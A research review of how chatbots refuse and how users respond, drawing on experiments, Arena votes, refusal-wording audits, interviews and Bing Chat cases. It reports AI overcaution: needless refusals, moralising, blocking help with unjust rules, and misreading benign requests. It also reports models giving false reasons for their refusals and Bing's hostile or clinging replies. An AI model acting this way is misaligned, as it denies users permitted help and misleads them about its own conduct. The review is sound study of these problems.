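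A likely explanation is that a bare refusal gives the user nothing to talk about except the refusal. The question about musicians introduces a new topic and is easy to answer. But "Why did you say that?", which kept the conversation on the offensive remark, did slightly worse than avoidance alone.

Criticism made almost no difference once the chatbot had offered a new topic. Sympathy did a little better than avoidance, but the researchers did not correct that result for the number of comparisons they made, so it may be due to chance. A chatbot that declines on principle could not honestly use the sympathetic wording anyway.

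The evidence on using a person's name is mixed. An earlier Alexa Prize report, *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (2020), found that using the name made a repeat offence less likely after polite avoidance but more likely when the chatbot asked why. Li, Soylu and Manning saw no benefit from adding the name to either reply. Their lowest rate of repeat offences, 40.6%, came from avoidance with both a name and a new topic. But the chatbot could use a name only if the user had volunteered one, and people who introduce themselves may be more cooperative to begin with.

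The 92% figure does not predict what the woman would do after version A. More than half of the offensive remarks were sexual, and many of the speakers may have wanted a reaction more than an answer. The chatbot was a scripted voice system from before ChatGPT. The study also counted offensive language, so it would have missed a user who politely repeated a question. It may still be true here that people find it easier to leave a subject when they are offered another. Version B offers to find the recount report, which changes the subject less than a question about music would, because the report concerns the same dispute.

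Li, Soylu and Manning raise an ethical concern about the reply that was most effective by their count. Alexa had a female voice by default, and a chatbot that changes the subject without remarking on sexual abuse may suggest that such behaviour is acceptable.

### How abusers and onlookers judge the replies

Chin, Molefi and Yi (2020), in *Empathy Is All You Need*, asked how abusers feel after different replies. Each participant talked in turn to three agents, one that avoided the abuse, one that responded with empathy and one that counterattacked, and reported feelings of anger, guilt and shame after each. The researchers chose these emotions because earlier work had linked them to how aggressively people behave. They ran the comparison in both text and speech.

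*Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (2021), a review of safety problems in chatbots, describes a 2020 experiment in which participants were assigned to threaten, insult or swear at agents that responded with avoidance, empathy or counterattacks. Participants felt less angry and more guilty with the empathetic agent, and they considered it the most capable. They rated the avoiding agent the most inappropriate and the least competent, and their opinions of the counterattacking agent were mixed. The experiment used older systems. Its participants were also playing an assigned role, so their guilt may not resemble the guilt of someone who lost their temper.

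Cercas Curry and Rieser (2019), in *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents*, collected replies to abuse from the systems of the time and asked crowd workers, as onlookers, how appropriate they were. "Polite refusal" consistently scored highly, while opinions of some other strategies varied with the rater's age and the severity of the abuse.

A polite evasion can therefore impress an onlooker, seem incompetent to the user who receives it, and fail to change what that user says next. The onlooker judges whether the chatbot behaved properly, while the user has to decide how to reply. If developers train a chatbot on onlookers' judgements alone, they may produce refusals that look dignified in a transcript but leave users to carry on as before.

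### What chat logs record after a refusal

Collections of real conversations with language models cover ordinary users as well as abusive ones. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) uses two of them. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes largely from a site where people compare models, and WildChat from a service that offered free access to ChatGPT in return for users' logs. The researchers looked for signs of dissatisfaction in the user's next message, such as rewording the request or pointing out a mistake.

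Liu and colleagues found no meaningful difference in how often refusals came just before negative, positive and randomly chosen user messages. In all three cases, refusals made up about 2.5% of the preceding replies in LMSYS-Chat-1M and under 1% in WildChat. If refusals provoked more rewording and complaint than other replies, they should have been more common before negative messages. The researchers conclude that users mostly react to unsatisfactory answers, not to refusals.

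That conclusion rests on few refusals. The researchers sampled 1,000 turns of each kind, so each WildChat sample contained fewer than ten refusals. Their automatic method also missed nearly two-thirds of the feedback in conversations they had checked by hand. And a user who gives up after a refusal leaves no next message to classify.

In *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026) studied WildChat users who asked for stories, a group that was refused more often. Among sensitive requests, 17% of the prompts that followed a refusal repeated the earlier text within two hours, compared with 8% of those that followed other replies. People also resend prompts for ordinary reasons, such as to get another version of a story, so a refusal roughly doubled the rate of something they already did. Most of the prompts that followed a refusal were not exact repeats.

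Even when the model had never refused, the same users made longer series of edits on explicit themes than on others. This suggests that they were more interested in those themes, and that their persistence was not mainly a reaction to being refused. Deshmukh and colleagues also linked related prompts across conversations and found that in 94% of cases, the closest earlier version of a prompt was in a different conversation. Researchers who stop counting at the end of a conversation will therefore record some people as having left when they have only opened a new chat.

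These figures are only loosely related to the prediction that a bare refusal leads to more rewording than a refusal with a reason. Neither team compared the two kinds of refusal, and an exact repeat involves no rewording.

Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) also studied LMSYS-Chat-1M in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, looking for hostility towards the assistant. They estimate that about 0.9% of users' messages contained some form of mistreatment. Users were more likely to be hostile in the message after an apology from the assistant. This held in 20 of 23 models, and also when the researchers excluded refusals. The result resembles the experiments in which an apology made a rejection worse, but the apology may not have caused the hostility here, because an assistant often apologises when it has made a mistake or the user is already annoyed. The models that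 apologised more received less hostility after their replies.

Zeng and colleagues also found that models differed most in how hostile users' first messages were, before the model had written anything. Some models attracted more hostile users, so a high rate of abuse does not show that a model's refusals provoked it. Insults and threats did build up over a session, as one would expect if frustration accumulates. All these logs come from older models, and the ones Zeng and colleagues used date from 2023.

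### Recent tests with scripted users

Researchers have also tested newer models over several turns, but mostly with a script or another model in the user's place. Deng and colleagues call the pattern in version A "refusal looping". In their example, the assistant says "I cannot encourage illegal behavior", the user argues that nobody is getting hurt, and the assistant repeats the sentence. They say the user then escalates or stops responding, and they recommend acknowledging the user's point of view after a refusal. The recommendation is sensible, but the simulation can't show that looping causes escalation, since its users followed a script.

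Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, sent eight models a harmless request followed by four increasingly hostile messages. They ran 48 conversations with each model, in English and Chinese. By the last message, Gemini 3.1 Pro had said in 24 of its 48 conversations that it would not continue, without mentioning any way to resume, and GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 15. Four other models never did. Claude Fable 5 said in all 48 that it was still available, but did some work on the task in only seven, compared with 38 for GPT-5.5.

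User frustration alone rarely led the models to end a conversation. In a smaller comparison, the scripted user stayed frustrated without insulting the model, and only one of 64 conversations ended with the model declaring that it would not continue. Such declarations were not always final. Four conversations contained one after the fourth message, but when the script sent a fifth, the model repeated its declaration in only one of them.

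*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) measured how often chatbots repeat advice that a user has declined. A scripted user with suicidal thoughts repeatedly turned down advice to seek outside help, then changed the subject. The chatbot recommended outside help again afterwards in 53.6% of 2,550 conversations. The rate was 99.3% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 1.3% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. There can be good reason to repeat such advice when a life may be at risk. In less serious conversations, though, repeated offers can become as mechanical as repeated refusals, which is a risk for version B because it offers help three times.

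### The second and third no

No study described here measured how people respond when a chatbot refuses the same request three times. The best-supported advice is to give the user something else to talk about. Doing so halved repeat offences among thousands of users, although these were abusive users of an old system. Giving a reason helps with an occasional refusal but may help less when the same reasons recur, which favours version B's practice of explaining once and not arguing the point again. The idea that an exact repeat annoys people more than a reworded one is still only a prediction from theories of conversation.

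To test the two versions directly, researchers would need participants who want something from the chatbot. They could recruit people who believe a claim that public records contradict, and ask them to get the chatbot to agree. Its first reply would be "I'd rather not discuss that", "I don't agree", or a statement of disagreement that gives one reason. Its later replies would either repeat the first word for word or say that the answer has not changed. The chatbot would also offer half the participants help with something else. These choices produce 12 combinations, two of which are versions A and B. The other ten would show which differences between A and B matter.

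Participants should be free to stop, because stopping is one of the outcomes. But only people who press on receive a third refusal, and those who press on after hearing a reason may be more stubborn than those who press on after a bare no. If the researchers compared only ratings of the third reply, they would be comparing different sorts of people. They could avoid this by counting every participant, including those who stop, in the results for the version that participant started with, and by running a second experiment in which everybody has to send three messages.

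The experiment would need roughly 2,000 people, or about 170 in each group, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if 60% of people asked again under one combination and 45% under another. The researchers would sort each next message into repeats, rewordings, abuse and changes of subject, and check whether the chatbot kept to its position. Afterwards they would ask participants how they felt, what they thought of the system and whether they believed it was hiding something. The next day, they would invite participants to use the same chatbot for an unrelated task, to see whether they were still willing to come back.

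## Votes and audits: how chatbots refuse in practice and what users choose

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers wrote the refusals or staged the situations that led to them. Votes and audits cover the refusals chatbots produce without such direction. A vote records which of two replies a person preferred. In an audit, researchers send many models the same requests and classify the replies.

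### Two replies side by side

Chatbot Arena is a public website where a visitor types a request, reads replies from two chatbots and picks the better one or declares a tie. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analysed 49,938 of these comparisons, each covering a single request and its two replies.

To find the refusals among nearly 100,000 replies, Pasch labelled 3,500 by hand and used most of them to train a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. It separates ethical refusals from technical ones, such as a reply that the model has no live data. It also picks out disclaimers, in which the chatbot states a reservation but attempts the task. The classifier was right on 88% of the labelled replies kept out of the training.

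| Type of reply | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Ethical disclaimer | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Pasch then adjusted for which models were competing, how long each reply was and how closely it matched the request. An ethical refusal still lowered the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points and a technical refusal by about 21.

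Technical refusals are excuses in the sense used in research on unwelcome decisions at work, where excuses also generally did better than justifications. But the votes don't show that people dislike moral reasons, because Pasch's category of ethical refusals mixes bare refusals with explained and moralising ones. One of Pasch's examples is "I'm sorry, I cannot help with that request", in answer to a question about hacking a computer. That reply gives no reason and counts as ethical only because of what the user asked.

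Technical and ethical refusals also tend to follow different requests. A chatbot may give a technical refusal when asked for something like today's gold price, which the rival chatbot may be no better able to provide. After an ethical refusal, the voter often sees the rival do what the first chatbot declined to do, which makes the refusal look unnecessary. Few people see that comparison when they use one chatbot at home.

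Voters were much more tolerant of a helpful answer with an ethical disclaimer than of an ethical refusal. Against an ordinary answer, the answer with a disclaimer won 27% of the time and the refusal won 4%.

### Longer refusals and more serious requests

Pasch also tested whether the form of a refusal mattered. Ethical refusals that were longer by one standard deviation, a measure of the typical spread in length, won 9 percentage points more often. The same increase in length helped replies in general by about 8 points, so most of the benefit is not specific to refusals and offers little support for explaining them. For technical refusals, length made no clear difference.

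Refusals also did better when their content was closer to the request. The gain was 1.6 points for ethical refusals and 2.5 for technical ones, compared with 0.6 for replies in general. This small effect gives some support to mentioning what the user asked for instead of sending a stock phrase. Neither measure distinguishes a reason from an offer of other help, or either from padding.

Refusals also won more often when the request was more serious. Pasch ran the requests that had drawn ethical refusals through an OpenAI moderation tool, which flags content such as violence, hatred and illegal activity. The tool flagged only 30% of them. The rest included light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Refusals won 11% of the time when the tool had flagged the request and 7% when it had not. For requests about illegal activity, they won 15% of the time, lost 34% and tied 51%.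 In many of those ties, both chatbots probably refused.

### The people who vote

Visitors to the arena choose to be there, as Pasch acknowledges, and they may judge refusals differently from other users. Some may be curious about what each chatbot will do and have no particular need for the answer. They might ask for something forbidden just to see which chatbot complies, and then vote for that one. Someone asking a medical question has more to lose from a wrong answer and may prefer a cautious reply.

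Researchers can also collect votes during everyday use. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a ranking built by occasionally asking people, mid-chat, to compare their current model's reply with one from a randomly chosen rival. Like arena visitors, these users had strong preferences about length and formatting.

A vote in either setting doesn't record the voter's reason. A refusal may lose because it offended them, because it was useless, or because the other reply was excellent.

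### Leaving, staying and going elsewhere

Lost votes matter more to a company if the voters are willing to use a different product. In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) modelled that choice using votes from the same site, by then renamed LMArena. Their discrete choice model estimates how much people value each option's features from the options they pick. It covers both whether a person makes a risky request and which chatbot they think replies best, given that either one may refuse.

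In Kireyev and Vitorino's model, proprietary chatbots give better answers and have a larger market share, but they refuse more. Open-source chatbots are weaker overall and compete by answering risky requests that proprietary ones turn down. Kireyev and Vitorino conclude that forcing every chatbot to follow the same refusal policy could strengthen the proprietary companies, because their rivals would lose that advantage. The market shares are estimated from votes between two free replies on one page, and voters did not have to move their work or subscription to another company.

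Chat logs show more directly what people do. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat to measure whether users wrote again after a refusal. Liu and colleagues had searched the same logs for complaints, a method that could not detect people who left.

Chatbots choose their words with some randomness, so the same model will sometimes refuse a request and sometimes answer an almost identical one. Kireyev used the new method to compare users whose first requests were nearly the same in content and risk, so that chance largely decided who was refused. The comparison covered 15 models and gave reasonably precise estimates for 13 combinations of a model and a set of logs.

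For seven of the 13 models, a refusal made users less likely to write again, by between 3 and 17 percentage points. The largest drop was for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. The other six models showed no clear effect. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of these six, users were 8 points more likely to continue after a refusal, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out a drop. Kireyev attributes this result to users who kept retrying the refused request.

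An overall effect near zero can result from two opposite reactions, with some people giving up and others staying to argue. The method counts any further message as continuing, whether it is an insult, a rewording or a new topic. It also misses people who try again in a new chat. Because it treats all refusals alike, it does not show whether giving a reason would have kept more people in the conversation.

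### One refusal, coded in three layers

Li and colleagues audited the wording that these studies leave out. They sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models and collected 3,200 replies. Most of the requests came from SORRY-Bench, a test set of requests that models are supposed to refuse, and the rest came from LMSYS-Chat-1M. The requests covered 14 kinds of harm, including violent crime, defamation and copyright infringement.

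The coding scheme has three layers. The first records what the reply does, the second records the reason it gives for refusing, and the third records how it words the refusal and what it adds. In one of the researchers' practice examples, a user asked for a persuasive email encouraging atheism, with an emphasis on critical thinking, and Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from March 2024, declined.

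| Layer | Question for the coder | Evidence in the reply | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Did the user get what they asked for? | There is no email | Non-compliance |
| Reason | Which reason is closest to the words of refusal? | The model does not create content that encourages religious or non-religious beliefs | Policy |
| Wording | Does the reply reject the task outright? | "I can't produce the kind of persuasive email" | Explicit |
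| Additions | Does it soften, judge or redirect? | "I'm afraid" | Apology or regret |
| | | "My role is to provide factual, objective information" | Reference to the model's role |
| | | "I would suggest looking", followed by another approach | Offer of an alternative, presented as the better course |

Although the reply warned that such an email "could be considered propaganda", the coders did not record a negative judgement of the request. Their rules count a reply as judging the request if it calls the request inappropriate, but not if it only names a kind of forbidden content. The user, who had asked for an appeal to reason, might not have seen the difference.

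Under this scheme, "I'd rather not discuss that" in the mayoral conversation counts as a bare refusal with implicit wording, because it expresses reluctance without rejecting the task outright. Version B is harder to classify because its reason is that the claim is false. The scheme was designed for harmful requests and includes only inability, policy and ethics as reasons.

Li and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to code all the replies and compared its codes with those for 100 replies that two of the researchers had coded by hand. The model's codes matched the human codes for 95% of actions and 94% of reasons. They were less reliable for some of the additions, matching in about 80% of cases on whether a reply had presented an alternative as morally better.

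### What 16 models wrote

The models refused 77% of the requests in their own words. They complied fully with 17% and partly with 4%, and a safety filter blocked most of the rest. Zheng and colleagues defined partial compliance differently but also found it rare in the nine models they tested.

Of the refusals, 70% gave an ethical reason, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited policy and 1% cited inability. Most (90%) were explicitly worded as refusals, 55% offered an alternative and 39% supplied one.

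These refusals don't lead up to a no in the gradual way that conversation analysts describe. Only about 3% of the refusals gave any explanation before the no, and none of the 16 models hedged. This style has the advantage that a user would rarely be unsure whether the model had refused, but the wording does very little to soften the refusal.

The averages hide large differences between models. The next table gives the share of each model's refusals that had a particular feature.

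| Model | No reason | Apology | Calls the request wrong | Offers an alternative | Supplies an alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 94% | 4% | 4% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 23% | 40% | 55% | 52% | 66% |
| GPT-5.3 | 9% | 4% | 61% | 85% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1% | 40% | 88% | 76% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8% | 0% | 78% | 56% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 68% | 0% | 10% | 40% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 18% | 61% | 72% | 52% | 45% |
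| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5% | 4% | 91% | 13% | 67% |

GPT-4o hardly varied its refusals. Of the refusals that gave no reason, 72% were the same sentence, "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." The two Llama 3.1 models also used a template, though without the apology. These three models are older than the others in the audit.

OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of refusals, but those released in early 2026 did so in only 0 to 4%. Llama 3.1 never apologised, and Qwen3-32B still does so most of the time. Li and colleagues regard the decline in apologies as a loss of courtesy, but experiments on people turning each other down suggest that an apology often fails to soften a rejection and can make it worse.

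### From stock phrases to moral judgements

Over the same period, OpenAI's models also became more likely to tell users that their request was wrong. GPT-4o did so in 4% of its refusals and GPT-5.3 in 61%. Users of the older model were likely to get a curt sentence with no explanation, while users of the newer one are more likely to get a reason, an offer of other help and a reproach. The typical fault in these refusals may therefore have changed from terseness to moralising.

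Anthropic's models did not change in the same way. Claude Opus 3, from early 2024, already passed judgement on many requests, and the rate fell from 88% to 78% between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.6. The main audit includes only one generation of Llama and one of Qwen, so it can't show how those models changed. The evidence for a shift comes mostly from one company's models, and from the three models that relied on bare refusals being the oldest.

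Chatbots can apologise and still moralise. Zappavigna (2025), in *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, found that they tend to open refusals apologetically and then become sterner, telling users what is "important" and "not appropriate". Qwen3-32B often did both, apologising in 61% of its refusals and calling the request wrong in 72%.

Some of this severity may be justified. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, had labelled every request in the audit unsafe, and many were appalling. In the robot experiment by Jackson and colleagues, viewers thought a rebuke was about right for a student who wanted to search someone's wallet, but far too harsh for one who wanted a hint in a game. Most of the arena's ethical refusals were to requests that a moderation tool had not flagged. A reproach would be most irritating in response to such requests, but the audit does not show how often models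 reproach users for them.

Requests about suicide and self-harm are different because the person asking may be the one in danger. The models showed the most sympathy when refusing these requests. They called them wrong less often than other requests, but still did so in about 40% of refusals. Li and colleagues point out that people considering self-harm may already feel ashamed, and that clinical guidance calls for a non-judgemental attitude. A model can refuse to describe a method and urge the person to get help without condemning them for asking.

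A sympathetic refusal can also imply a judgement about the user. When a user asked where to stab someone to paralyse them, Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused and encouraged the user to see a mental health professional if they were having thoughts of harming others. The coders counted this as empathy, but someone researching a crime novel might think it implied that they were dangerous or ill.

Nobody asked users how any of these replies came across. The 61% rate for GPT-5.3 is based on sentences that met a definition, and some readers would not take offence at such a sentence. Kireyev's method could answer part of the question, because it works for any feature that varies by chance between replies to similar requests. A researcher could compare how often users wrote again when they happened to receive a reproach and when they happened to receive a plain no.

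### Refusing to help people break bad rules

A moral reason for refusing can also be mistaken. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) tested this in *Blind Refusal* with 1,290 invented requests for help getting round a rule. In most of them, the rule had an obvious defect: the body that imposed it had no authority, the rule was unjust or absurd, someone was applying it unfairly, or the user had a compelling reason for an exception. One request came from a journalist living under censorship. A smaller group concerned fair rules, for comparison.

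The researchers put the requests to 18 model configurations from seven families. When the rule was defective, the models failed to give usable advice in 75.4% of cases. They distinguished somewhat between good and bad rules, helping with 24.6% of requests to evade a defective rule and 4.2% of requests to evade a fair one. When the researchers excluded requests for knowledge that could be dangerous in other hands, the models still declined 59.6% of the time.

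Pattison and colleagues call this a failure of moral reasoning. In their view, a model that refuses regardless of whether a rule deserves obedience treats every breach alike. Helping more often does not solve the problem by itself. Grok 4 helped with 58% of requests to evade defective rules, but also with about a third of requests to evade fair ones.

In 56.5% of these refusals, according to the model that classified the replies, the chatbot had considered whether the rule was legitimate and declined anyway, so "blind" is not quite the right word for many of them. The true figure is probably lower, because human reviewers found such consideration less often than the classifying model did.

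Some of the refusals are also defensible. A chatbot has only the tenant's account of a dispute with a landlord and can't check it. Getting round the rule might expose the tenant to eviction, while a formal complaint might succeed. A reply that explained how to complain would count as a refusal in this study, because the user had asked for a way round the rule.

The study still identifies a weakness in one kind of explained refusal. If a user has just argued that a rule is unjust, "I can't help you break the rules" doesn't address their argument. A reply such as "That sounds unfair, but I won't help you forge the form, because you could be prosecuted" at least gives a reason the user hasn't already disputed.

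### Reasons that may not be true

Both audits recorded what the models wrote, and the stated reason for a refusal may not be the real one. The Oversight Board asked ten models for flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders around the world. The models refused 14% of requests about countries with permissive speech laws and 34% of requests about countries with restrictive ones, although the researchers sent every request from Australia.

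Some models explained their refusals by citing rules that did not seem to exist. They declined to criticise Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman or President Xi Jinping because, they said, they never criticise named leaders. The same models then produced flyers against President Trump or King Charles without mentioning such a rule. The Oversight Board warns that a model's account of its own behaviour, however confident, is not reliable evidence of what caused it.

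This weakens the case for explaining refusals the way chatbots currently do. In the experiments, people rated a refusal with a reason as more transparent than a bare one, but they could not check the reason. A user who is told about a non-existent policy is worse informed than one who reads "I can't help with that", and may repeat the false explanation to others.

Companies also change what their models refuse, sometimes without an announcement. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, built a system that tracks refusals on more than 400 social issues over time, and found that it could detect these unannounced changes. When Li and colleagues repeated their audit after about three months, with 13 of the same models and a partly new set of requests, the style of refusal had barely changed. A model's refusal style therefore seems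 fairly stable, but it doesn't reliably predict its successor's, as the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5.3 shows.

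## Interviews and case reports: users in distress, and systems that end conversations

Votes and audits assess each refusal as a separate reply, but a user who has confided in the same chatbot for months may take a refusal as a sudden change in how it treats them. Interviewers can ask what people expected beforehand and what they thought of the refusal later, though a handful of interviews can't show how common a reaction is. Case reports can't show this either, but some describe systems that end the conversation, which the experiments barely cover.

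### Refusals from a chatbot people confide in

In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied people in the United States who use language models for mental health support. In August 2025 they surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals, who included therapists, psychologists, peer support specialists and community workers. Only 13 of the 32 users had met a refusal while seeking support.

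In the survey, both groups rated example refusals on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. Professionals gave an average rating of 4.07 and users 3.64, both close to the middle. The gap is about a quarter of the typical spread of scores, so people disagreed much more within each group than between the groups. Participants also expected the refusals to be more helpful in the long term (4.07) than in the short term (3.49), but these were guesses. The examples came from news stories and Reddit, where people are more likely to post about bad experiences than good ones.

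In the interviews, participants described much stronger feelings than those averages suggest. One man came to think of ChatGPT as a friend after reading newspaper articles about people who talked to AI characters and hearing about his acquaintances' wonderful conversations. When it would not discuss something with him, he reacted with "how dare you?" and felt he was losing a friend. Another participant saw the chatbot only as a tool but still felt "kind of betrayed" when it would not help with an online quarrel, because the participant thought it should have been on the user's side.

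Some refusals hurt because the system had misunderstood the user. A man remarked to a chatbot that one drink now tired him, though a couple had not when he was young. The chatbot replied that it could not give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. He had wanted to talk about getting older. He felt "infantilized", since he obviously knew that doctors existed, and he began to wonder what the company might do with what he had shared. A woman who used ChatGPT as a spiritual guide was thinking about how to use a prayer in a ritual when it told her, "I can't break curses for you," which she had not asked it to do.

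Both replies gave more than a refusal. The man got a reason and a suggestion, and the woman at least learned how the system had interpreted her request. But both replies declined requests that the users had not made. A reason can therefore make a refusal worse if it shows that the system has mistaken the user for someone else, such as a patient after a diagnosis.

Feelings also changed with time. The man who had felt he was losing a friend later decided that ChatGPT had been right to tell him to seek help, and wished he had listened sooner. He attributed this partly to living ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre. The participant who had felt betrayed also came to see the refusal as a machine trying to be safe, but still felt that nobody could help. A questionnaire straight after the refusal would have recorded both as upset, but would not have captured how their views later differed.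 The first man's change of mind doesn't show that the refusal was well worded, since he might have taken its advice earlier if it had not made him so angry.

### Why one user preferred the hard refusal

The users divided refusals into "hard" and "soft". A hard refusal is a plain system message such as "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." A soft refusal moves the conversation to something else, often without a clear no.

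One woman, who manages a disability, talks to chatbots partly to save her energy for the people she can be with. She began having personal conversations with ChatGPT after a parent died in an accident. Her first hard refusal made her feel ashamed, as if she had done something wrong, but she came to prefer hard refusals because she could tell when one was happening and that something she had said had triggered it. Soft refusals seemed gentler at first, but she learned to recognise their stock phrases inside paragraphs that were supposedly continuing the conversation. This made it harder to know which parts of a reply to trust, and she said it "pollutes the voice" of something meant to support her.

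Her experience raises a doubt about the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, in which 480 participants rated partial compliance by far the best way of refusing. Those participants saw each chatbot only briefly. Someone who uses one chatbot for months can learn to recognize its evasions, and may then resent the earlier ones too. One woman's account can't overturn the participants' ratings, and a soft refusal is not quite the same as partial compliance, but her account suggests running the experiment for longer. Redirecting users openly would avoid the concealment she disliked.

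### What users and professionals asked for

Both groups wanted chatbots to explain their limits before users come to rely on them. One professional tells all her patients that she must act if she becomes seriously worried that they will kill themselves, so the rule does not surprise them in a crisis. Another compared the ideal notice to the list of side effects on a medicine label. Such a notice would make a later refusal less of a shock, though people may skim it as they skim medicine labels.

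Users also wanted a chance to clarify before the chatbot refused. The man who had mentioned his drinking suggested it ask something like "It seems like you're saying x. Am I right?" One professional discussed a user who had asked where to find methamphetamine. She could see why a chatbot would decline, but in her own practice she would ask what the person hoped to get from it. They might, for example, have a landlord who would accept the drug instead of rent. A chatbot that asked this could still refuse to help find a dealer but offer help with the rent. Such questions suit requests that the system may have misread better than they suit insults, since asking abusive users why they had said something did not stop them in the Alexa experiment.

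When a refusal was unavoidable, users wanted the chatbot to blame its own limits. The woman who preferred hard refusals liked a line from the companion app Replika, "Sorry, I'm still learning how to talk about this topic." The line appeals because it reassures users that they did nothing shameful, but it is honest only if the system is going to learn. If the company has permanently ruled the topic out, the line is a false excuse that also encourages users to try again later. "My developers have limited what I say about this, and there was nothing wrong with asking" would give the same reassurance truthfully.

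The same woman proposed a "listening mode", in which a user could keep writing after the chatbot stopped replying in its usual voice. The chatbot could then withhold a kind of help without withdrawing from the person, whereas many refusals do both.

The professionals mostly defended referrals to human help, because they could not predict how someone in crisis would take anything else a chatbot wrote. But one said that a bare crisis number could make people feel the AI was "hanging up on them". The woman with a disability worried that 988, the American crisis line, might send the police to her door, and described a call in which it had checked her location. She also found advice to "take a walk outside" insensitive to disabled people. One professional suggested asking which of two crisis services the person would prefer, since even a small choice reminds people that they have some control.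 Companies may prefer a standard message for legal reasons. As Tang and colleagues point out, a 2025 California law requires operators of companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services.

Another professional suggested that a chatbot could give someone a list of services and later ask which ones they had called, relying on their wish not to disappoint it. This might get some people to call, but the idea is more troubling because it would also use, and perhaps strengthen, the attachment that had made refusals so painful for some of the users.

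### Refusals felt as rejection

In *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, Ni and Yang (2025) propose a general concept for experiences like that of the man who thought ChatGPT was his friend. They call it "Abrupt Refusal Secondary Harm", the psychological harm that occurs when a safety system stops an emotional conversation without any transition. Their article is a viewpoint that draws on theories of counselling, quotations from an earlier study of people who used chatbots for mental health, and one anonymised post from the Chinese social network RedNote. They did no interviews of their own. The person who wrote the post had felt "100% unconditional empathy" from a chatbot until an automated warning about trauma and self-harm interrupted. Ni and Yang say the interruption left this person distressed, isolated and disoriented.

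They argue by analogy with therapy. Professional ethics forbid therapists to abandon a patient by ending treatment without preparation, because the patient may conclude that nobody can be trusted. A chatbot has none of a therapist's duties, but someone who has told it painful things may feel similarly safe with it. If a script then replaces its usual replies, that person may feel rejected or ashamed and become less willing to ask anyone for help.

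The last step is the most serious and the least certain. The post describes someone who was already in trouble, so it can't show how much of the distress came from the manner of the refusal. Ni and Yang acknowledge this and call for studies that separate existing distress from distress caused by the way the request was refused. They have a good argument for running such studies soon. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of suicidal planning or intent, which would be about a million people out of 700 million. If abrupt refusals harmed one in a hundred of them, that would be about ten thousand people.

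Ni and Yang propose a gradual refusal, which they call the "Compassionate Completion Standard". The chatbot would explain its limits near the start. When a risk appeared, it would acknowledge the user's feelings, say in plain language that a safety rule applied, and offer two to four safe options. It would take responsibility for the limit ("These limits are about how I'm designed, not about you"), plan a next step with the user and leave a way to resume.

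That sentence about responsibility is close to what the interviewed users wanted. Other sample lines are weaker. A frightened person who reads "Some of my safety rules might limit this topic" can't tell whether the chatbot has refused. Another line mentions what is "safe for both of us", which implies that the chatbot is in danger too. Nobody has yet tested the whole sequence, and Ni and Yang want trials to check whether the kinder steps keep people in dangerous conversations for longer. The protocol also has many steps and assumes that the user will stay for all of them.

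### Bing Chat in February 2023

In February 2023 Microsoft let a limited number of people test a chatbot built into its search engine, Bing. The Decoder's *Microsoft restricts interactions with Bing bot after users receive strange responses* (2023) collected several of its bizarre or hostile replies. The chatbot accused one user of lying and demanded an apology from another. When someone asked where to see the new Avatar film, it insisted that the year was still 2022 and told them, "You have not been a good user." In another chat it begged the user not to leave.

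Microsoft said that very long sessions could confuse the model. From 17 February it allowed only five turns in a session and 50 in a day, then raised the limits slightly within a few days. The company said that most users' sessions were shorter than five messages. A limit like this can interrupt someone at an awkward moment, but users have little reason to feel singled out, because it applies to everybody, it has a public explanation, and they can carry on in a new session.

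The following week, Bing ended a conversation with a Bloomberg reporter in a very different way, as she described in The Star's *Microsoft Bing AI ends chat when prompted about ‘feelings’*. She thanked the chatbot for being so cheerful and said she was glad to be talking to such a helpful search engine. Bing said she was very welcome and offered to help with anything she needed. It then suggested several questions, including "How do you feel about being a search engine?" When she clicked on that one, Bing replied, "I'm sorry but I prefer not to continue this conversation", and asked for patience because it was still learning. She wrote, "Did I say something wrong?" and Bing returned several blank responses.

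The refusal passed the test of whether the boundary held, because Bing revealed nothing about its feelings. It clearly failed the test of what the user does next. The reporter asked whether she was to blame instead of accepting the ending or changing the subject, and Bing's silence left her question unanswered. The refusal probably also failed the test of what the user thinks of the system, since she told her readers that Microsoft's new restrictions seemed more severe and that Bing was "going mum". She did not say how she felt. She may have been more curious than hurt, because she was a reporter trying out a new product, but a lonely user who got the same replies might have believed they had done something wrong.

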